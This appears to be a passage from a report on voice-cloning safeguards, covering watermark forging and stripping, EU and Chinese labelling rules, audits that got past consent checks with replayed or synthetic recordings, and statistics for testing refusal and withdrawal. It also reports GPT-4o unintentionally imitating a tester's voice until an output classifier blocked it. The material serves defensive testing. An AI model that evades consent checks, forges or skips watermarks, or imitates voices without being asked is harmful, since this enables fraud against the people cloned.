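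Forging a watermark may matter more than removing one in disputes about consent. Someone could add a watermark to a genuine recording of Lopez to make her real words look synthetic, or put an authorized payload into an unauthorized clone. With a public generator such as AudioSeal's, anyone can write any 16-bit number into any audio. Fletcher says that nobody can copy SynthID's patterns onto audio that ElevenLabs didn't generate, but gives no test results. The service can detect false payloads by storing a fingerprint of each clip beside its log entry. If the payload in an advertisement leads to the entry for chapter three of an audiobook, the advertisement won't match the stored fingerprint.

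### Open models without the watermark

Most audio watermarks are added by a separate program after the model generates the speech. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) classes AudioSeal among these "post-hoc" methods. This works well when a company runs the model on its own servers, because customers receive only the marked audio. When a developer releases the model for download, users run both steps themselves and can skip the watermarking. Skipping it requires no skill in signal processing and leaves no watermark for a detector to find.

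Researchers have tried adding the watermark as the speech is generated. Many speech models first produce a series of tokens that stand for short pieces of sound, and a watermark can favor certain tokens in a pattern that a detector recognizes. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) tests such a method on two speech models and reports p-values, the chance that unmarked audio would show the pattern at least as strongly. The typical p-value was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for CosyVoice3 and 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ for Spark-TTS. With a simpler version of the method, it was only 0.03 on CosyVoice3, too weak to count as a detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. The program that picks the tokens usually adds this kind of watermark, and if so, a user who has the model's weights can generate speech without it by using a different program.

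The alternative is to change the weights so that the model can't easily produce unmarked sound. Stable Signature does this for images by fine-tuning the last part of the generator until every picture contains a fixed signature. For audio, *Collaborative watermarking for adversarial speech synthesis* (2023) describes training a vocoder together with a detector, so that the vocoder learns to make speech that the detector can recognize. The vocoder adds the mark as it produces the waveform, so there is no separate watermarking step to skip, but a user could still swap in another vocoder.

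*Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024) describes watermarking a model's training data. A music model trained on marked recordings produced marked music, even with a different final decoder. After further training of the model, the detector still identified more than 75% of its output, with one false alarm per thousand unmarked clips. This is encouraging for developers who release model weights, though cloned speech may behave differently and longer training by a determined user might weaken the watermark further. Wen and colleagues, however, list retraining on marked speech among the ways a watermark might disappear.

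A signature in the weights also has to be the same for every user, or at least for every downloaded copy. It can show that a clip came from a certain open model, but not whose voice the clip imitates or whether that person agreed.

### Duties to mark synthetic audio

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, including cloned voices, to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, for systems that reached the market on or after that day. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers of older systems until December 2, 2026, so the duty now covers those systems too. It also covers open-source systems, which the act exempts from many of its other rules.

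The act requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it doesn't specify a technique or a detection rate. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June with practical steps for meeting this requirement. Because no single method is reliable enough, the code calls for at least two layers of marking in most cases, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). For audio, these are signed, time-stamped metadata and an inaudible watermark.

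Current watermarking practice falls furthest short on interoperability. When only a company's own website can detect its watermark, a listener has to guess which company's tool made a clip before choosing where to check it. A shared detector that tried every major watermark would serve people better, and since several companies already use SynthID, the remaining obstacles are probably more commercial than technical.

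China's rules are older and more specific. Its Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, require cloned speech to carry both an audible label, such as a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The hidden label must include the provider's name or code and a number for the content. Watermarks are encouraged but not compulsory. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell their users when they find one. A provider can omit the audible label if a user asks and accepts responsibility for labeling, but must then keep a record of the user for at least six months.

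The Chinese content number is closer to what Lopez needs, because it could point to a log entry. A signal that means only "AI-generated" can satisfy the European duty, and an authorized audiobook and a fraudulent clone would both carry it. Neither set of rules requires the mark to show whether the speaker consented.

Watermarking all synthetic speech can also harm people who speak through a device in their own restored voice, because a bank that rejected all watermarked speech would lock them out. Still, an inaudible watermark is less intrusive than a spoken notice before each sentence, and data in the watermark could let the bank confirm, with the user's permission, that the voice belongs to the person using it.

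## Testing that a system refuses unauthorized cloning

Cloning companies describe their consent checks in some detail but rarely publish how often the checks fail. Most of the public evidence comes from outsiders who tried to clone someone's voice and recorded whether the service blocked the attempt. These audits are good at exposing a missing check, but they have been too small to measure how well an existing one works.

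### The Consumer Reports audit

Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, published the best-known audit in March 2025. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in his testimony, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that the team picked six companies whose tools were free or cheap and whose safeguards differed. For each product, the researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from publicly available audio. They also sent the companies questions and read their privacy policies, according to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*.

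| Product | Safeguard in March 2025 | What the researchers found | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box or similar statement | Cloned easily | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box or similar statement | Cloned easily | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box or similar statement | Cloned easily | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box or similar statement | Cloned easily | Free |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | Accepted a recording played from a computer | $1 |
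| Descript | A consent statement read aloud | Another cloning tool could produce the statement | Free |

Descript had the strongest consent check. But like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, it asked new customers for no more than a name and an email address, so anyone who got past the check would have been hard to trace.

Accounts of the audit differ on what Resemble AI required. Brookman told the senators it required a specific spoken phrase, as Descript did, while NBC Miami and the trade news site IT Brew mention only that users had to record live. Consumer Reports found that four companies lacked basic steps against unauthorized cloning, while NBC Miami says five had safeguards that were easy to bypass. The fifth is Resemble AI, which had a safeguard, but it failed.

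IT Brew reports that the clone Resemble AI made from the played recording was not a "compelling" imitation. The check failed, but the clone might not have fooled anyone. An audit that records only whether a service accepted the audio would count that clone the same as a perfect one.

The researchers used one employee's voice, which can show that a safeguard fails but not how often. If a service accepts the only unauthorized request it receives, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is above 5%. If it refuses, the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. This uncertainty hardly matters for the four products that relied on a ticked box, because they didn't examine the speaker and there is no reason to expect a different result with another voice. It matters a great deal for Descript, whose check might stop nearly all unauthorized attempts or only careless ones. Gradient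 Flow also notes that some of the companies never answered the questions, and that the others gave their own accounts of what they do.

### Other audits, before and since

In May 2024, Michigan Public (2024) carried an NPR report on tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers found every clip they heard from Speechify and PlayHT plausible, and PlayHT had no policy against cloning people without consent. A month later, the investigative outlet Proof examined eight platforms and found that most made little or no effort to confirm consent, according to letters from Senator Maggie Hassan published by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress (2026).

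Some of the audited products have changed. Speechify's API has required a spoken consent challenge since September 2026. ElevenLabs now watermarks its speech and offers a public detector, which Consumer Reports had recommended. But according to its guide to instant cloning, customers still only have to confirm that they have the right to use the voice.

In 2026, sixteen months after the Consumer Reports audit, the Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify Studio again, using one private person and one public figure, and found much the same gap. Two other findings matter for test design. A voice cloned in the paid Studio product also worked in Speechify's free reading product, so a tester who checked only Studio would miss a way to use the clone. A voice that the company's blog promoted as a "Barack Obama voice simulator" appeared in the product as "Mr. President", so searching for Obama's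 name would not have found it. The group was arguing against the company, but others can repeat both checks.

In April 2026 Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED how many attempts at nonconsensual cloning each had detected, and how many of those it caught before making the clone. No outside audit can supply these figures. She also asked ElevenLabs to estimate how often it succeeds in blocking clones of the public figures on its "no-go" list. ElevenLabs responded with a statement about its "comprehensive set of safeguards", and the other three did not immediately comment, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026).

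Such figures would be useful, but a company can count only the attempts it notices. Suppose a service blocks 950 cloning attempts, later discovers 50 clones that got through, and never learns of 500 more. It would report a success rate of 95%, but the true rate is 950 out of 1,500, or 63%. If the company got better at detecting clones after they were made, it would find more of the 500, and its reported success rate would fall. In a planned test, the tester makes every attempt and so knows the total.

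### When a conversational model copies its user

A model can also imitate somebody when no customer has asked it to. OpenAI's GPT-4o uses a single neural network to take in speech and answer in speech, so the user's voice is part of the input for its reply. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports rare cases during testing in which the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in one case the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice similar to the tester's. GPT-4o probably did by accident something similar to zero-shot text-to-speech, which is designed to speak new words in the voice from a recording.

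The usual consent checks don't apply here, because nobody uploads a reference recording or requests a clone. OpenAI instead restricts the output: it trained GPT-4o to answer in preset voices it created with actors, and it runs a separate classifier on the audio while the model is speaking. If the voice doesn't match the chosen preset, the system blocks the audio and ends the conversation. This is easier than running a block list, because the classifier has to recognize only one known voice and needs no stored template of the user's voice.

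OpenAI tested the classifier on speech in other preset voices, clips where the model had picked up a voice from its input, and recordings of people. The classifier's recall, the share of wrong voices it caught, was 1.0 in English and in other languages. Its precision, the share of flagged voices that were wrong, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI concluded that the remaining risk was minimal.

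A recall of 1.0 is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of clips. A system that caught all of 30 clips could still miss nearly one in ten in the long run, while catching all of 3,000 would rule out a miss rate much above one in a thousand.

The precision is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how many of the test clips had the wrong voice. If half of them did, a precision of 0.96 would mean about 4.2 false alarms per 100 ordinary clips (0.04/0.96), since the classifier caught every clip with the wrong voice. If the same false-alarm rate applied to whole conversations in everyday use, and the model accidentally imitated the user's voice in one conversation out of 10,000, the classifier would cut off about 417 ordinary conversations for each real imitation. The actual false-alarm rate is probably far lower, because few people would tolerate a product that cut them off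 so often. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier may end more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English. A false-alarm rate per hour of ordinary conversation would be more useful to users than the precision.

For many of its other audio tests, OpenAI turned written prompts into speech with Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model. It warns that such speech may not represent the intonation, background noise and cross-talk of real use. A test for unrequested imitation should therefore have volunteers hold long, ordinary conversations in their own voices, some in noisy rooms. The tester would compare each few-second segment of the system's reply with both the preset voice and the volunteer's. Any imitation that the volunteer hears before the classifier stops it should count, even if it lasts only a word or two. The 2024 figures apply to one model and one classifier, so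 a newer speech model needs its own test.

A cloning service could use the same idea by checking that each generated clip matches the person covered by the consent record, and blocking the clip if it matches somebody else.

### Volunteers and test cases

A proper test of a cloning service needs volunteers whose voices the tester may try to clone. They should first agree in writing to what the clones may say, who will hear the clones, and when the tester will delete them, and they should be able to drop out at any time. The tester does not show the service this agreement. If the service asks the tester to tick a box confirming permission, the tester can do so truthfully, and the test is still valid because the tick is the only evidence of permission the service receives.

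The company's lawyers should approve the test in advance, since most terms of service forbid cloning without proper consent. Its engineers shouldn't know which accounts belong to the testers, or they could treat those accounts more strictly.

Eight cases cover the life of a clone:

| Case | What the service receives | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| No consent | A volunteer's recording and nothing from the volunteer | Refuse |
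| Someone else's consent | One volunteer's recording and another's statement | Refuse |
| Old or altered statement | A statement from an earlier request, or one that somebody has edited | Refuse |
| Outside the scope | Valid consent, but a different user, language or purpose | Refuse this use and allow the agreed one |
| Withdrawn consent | A request to an existing clone after the volunteer withdrew | Refuse |
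| New upload after withdrawal | A fresh recording of the same volunteer, without new consent | Refuse |
| Famous voice by description | A description that fits a well-known person without naming them | Refuse, or return a voice that people don't take for that person |
| Valid consent | Everything the service asks for, from the right person | Allow |

A service could prevent every unauthorized clone by refusing all requests, so the last case is as important as the others. It should include people with many accents and languages, people with speech impairments, and people who can't speak and have to use the alternative the service offers. It should also include a volunteer who withdraws consent and later gives it again, because a permanent block is also a failure.

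A refusal is evidence that the consent check works only if the service refused because consent was missing. Many services also refuse noisy or very short recordings, so the tester should pair each unauthorized request with an authorized one that uses the same volunteer and the same reference recording. Suppose a tester makes 300 such pairs, and the service accepts 10 of the unauthorized requests. If it refuses both requests in 60 other pairs, the tester should exclude those pairs, because the recordings may have been unusable. The failure rate is then 10 out of 240, or 4.2%, instead of 10 out of 300, or 3.3%.

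To test whether a description can reproduce a famous voice, the tester needs a baseline, because a description such as "elderly British man, warm and unhurried" may produce a celebrity's near-double by chance. The tester can submit equally detailed descriptions that aren't based on anyone and ask listeners whether each resulting voice reminds them of someone. If listeners name the celebrity for 3% of the neutral descriptions and 30% of the targeted ones, the service has a problem. It would be best to recruit a few well-known people who agree to be imitated for this test.

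### Judging the audio as well as the refusal

The tester has to collect any audio the service produces and decide whether it sounds like the volunteer, because neither an error message nor a finished audio file shows whether the safeguard worked. A service that returns an error may have already played a preview, or the voice may still be usable through another product. A finished file may not contain the volunteer's voice, since some safeguards are designed to produce a different one.

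Speaker similarity scores can help show whether the output resembles a volunteer's voice, provided that the tester uses an embedding model that the service doesn't. If a service filters or trains its output with one embedding model, the output may score low on that model and still resemble the volunteer on another. The tester should also set the threshold using real recordings of the volunteers. A sensible threshold is the score that only 1% of pairs of recordings from different volunteers exceed. The tester can then check how many pairs from the same volunteer fall below it, to estimate how many good clones the test is likely to miss.

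Listeners should judge the same clips without being told the source of each one. Some listeners should be strangers, who first hear a real sample of the volunteer, and others should be friends or relatives, who may recognize a way of speaking that the embedding does not capture. The clips should include real recordings of the volunteer and of other people with similar voices. If a safeguard changes the voice, listeners should mistake the result for the volunteer no more often than they mistake those other people for the volunteer. A clip should count as a failure if either the verifier or the listeners identify the voice as the volunteer's.

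Averages can hide a serious failure. If 19 of 20 volunteers whose consent the service has recorded as withdrawn get outputs with a similarity of 0.15 to their own voices, and one gets 0.75, the average is 0.18. On the scale that Kim and colleagues used for VoiceBox, that would suggest that none of the outputs match the volunteers' voices, although one person's clone still works. The test should report the highest score and the number of volunteers with at least one failure. Since many models give a different result each time, it should also generate several outputs per volunteer and score the one closest to the volunteer's voice.

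With enough clips, some will pass the threshold by luck, so the highest score alone can mislead. If 1% of strangers' clips exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 200 unrelated clips does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The tester should therefore compare the highest score with the highest from an equal number of clips by real strangers, and have listeners judge close cases.

### How many attempts are enough

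Suppose a service passes every unauthorized attempt in a test. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 attempts, p is 0.99%. A handy approximation is 3/n, which gives 1%.

| Attempts without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
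|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A bound of 1% is decent, but a service that received 10,000 unauthorized requests could still grant about 100 of them. If the test of 300 finds one failure, the bound rises to 1.6%, and with three failures it rises to 2.6%.

Supporting "about 1%" for every forbidden case takes 300 attempts in each of the seven, or 2,100 in all. If a tester spread 300 attempts evenly over the cases, each would get about 43, and 43 clean results leave a bound of 6.7%. Pooling the results would be misleading, because a service may reliably reject the wrong speaker but almost never detect that consent was withdrawn.

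Independence is the assumption that testers are most likely to break. It is much easier to make 30 attempts with each of ten volunteers than to recruit 300 people, but whether a safeguard works depends partly on the voice. If it recognizes someone well on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if attempts on one person have nothing in common and 1 if they always give the same result. With m attempts per person, n attempts are worth roughly

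n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For ten volunteers with 30 attempts each, the bounds are very different:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent attempts | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

A test without failures gives no way of estimating ρ, because all the results are the same. It is safest to assume the worst value and use the number of volunteers, rather than attempts, as the sample size. Each of 300 volunteers can take part in several of the cases, so the test doesn't need 2,100 volunteers. They should differ in age, sex, language and accent, since 300 young English speakers would not represent most of the service's potential victims.

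Retries also affect the count. If a service allows ten tries, the tester should use up to ten and record the series as one attempt, since an impostor could keep trying too.

The bound covers only the kinds of attempt the tester made. A skilled attacker would look for the weakest point and adapt, so the service also needs specialists who try to break its checks by any means. A specialist's success reveals a flaw to fix but is little evidence of how often ordinary impostors succeed, so testers shouldn't combine the two kinds of result in one percentage.

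Wrongful refusals should be measured with the same care. If a service refuses 20 of 400 people with valid consent, the rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. If 40 of those people have a speech impairment and the service refuses 6 of them, the rate for that group is 15%, with an interval of about 6% to 30%. This result justifies concern, but the interval is too wide to show whether a later change has helped. The test should therefore recruit more people from such groups than their share of the population.

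### Measuring the time to shutdown

To test withdrawal, the tester makes an authorized clone of a volunteer's voice, has the volunteer withdraw consent by the route open to any speaker, and keeps requesting short, harmless sentences until the requests fail. The time to shutdown runs from when the volunteer submits the withdrawal request to the last successful synthesis. It should include any time the company spends verifying identity or waiting for a member of staff, because the clone still works during that time.

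Each test sentence should contain something new, such as a random number. Otherwise, the service may return stored audio, and the tester won't know whether it is still generating speech. The tester can request an old sentence separately to see whether stored clips remain available.

Here are invented results for a volunteer who withdraws at 10:00:00 on a Monday:

| Route | Last success | First refusal |
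|---|---|---|
| Website | 10:00:10 | 10:00:20 |
| Programming interface | 10:00:50 | 10:01:00 |
| Phone call already in progress | 10:14:30 | 10:14:40 |
| The company's free reading app | Tuesday, 09:20 | Tuesday, 09:30 |

The company might honestly say that it disables voices within a minute, but the test result is 23 hours and 20 minutes, because the clone remained usable for that long. The measurement is only as precise as the gap between the last successful request and the first refused one. Sending a request every ten seconds makes sense in the first minutes, and after a day, every ten minutes is enough.

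A refusal may also mean that the service is down or has limited the tester's account for sending too many requests. To rule this out, the tester should use the same account to request the same sentence in a second voice that is still authorized. If the service generates that sentence but still refuses the voice whose consent was withdrawn, the withdrawal is the likely reason.

The tester should repeat this with many volunteers, some of whom withdraw at night or on a weekend, when a process that relies on staff will be slowest. The longest shutdown time is more useful than the average, since 19 shutdowns within a minute and one after three days would average about 3.6 hours, which is not close to any of them. After 59 independent withdrawals, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 95% of shutdowns take no longer than the slowest one observed. The reason is that if 5% of all shutdowns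 took longer than some time T, the chance that all 59 would finish within T is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If a voice still works when the test ends, the tester should record its time as "more than 90 days", or however long the test lasted, because dropping it would remove the worst failure.

After the cloned voice stops working, the tester should try it again the next day, a week later, and after the company's backups have expired, in case an engineer has restored it from a backup. Each time, the tester can also upload a new recording of the volunteer's speech to check whether the service prevents the person's voice from being cloned again or has only disabled one voice ID.

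### When to repeat the test

A test result applies to the version of the service tested. The full test should be repeated whenever the company changes the speech model, the speaker matcher, the speech recognizer or any of their thresholds, or adds a product, a language or a way to submit audio. It is also worth repeating every year even if the service hasn't changed, because a synthetic-speech detector that worked in January may miss the output of a cloning tool released in June.

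Results from different versions of a system can't be combined. If a company runs 100 attempts on each of three successive versions without a failure, it has evidence that the current version's failure rate is below 3%, not the 1% that 300 attempts on that version would support. A company that updates its model every few weeks would find it expensive to repeat a large test each time. A reasonable compromise is to run a smaller automatic test with volunteers' stored recordings before every release, and the full test with listeners after major changes.

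Each full test should include volunteers the company has never encountered, in addition to the stored recordings. Engineers who fix a failure will check the fix on the voice that exposed it, and after a few rounds the system may handle the stored voices better than anyone else's.

A service that removes voices from the model itself has to test after every removal, because training the model to ignore one person can restore the voices of people removed earlier. Checking for this normally requires keeping recordings of people who asked for them to be deleted. An outside tester could avoid this by having volunteers' voices removed first, keeping their recordings, and trying to clone them after each later removal. If the volunteers' voices begin to return, the voices of people who really withdrew are probably returning too, and the company can go back to the last version that passed instead of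 releasing the new one.
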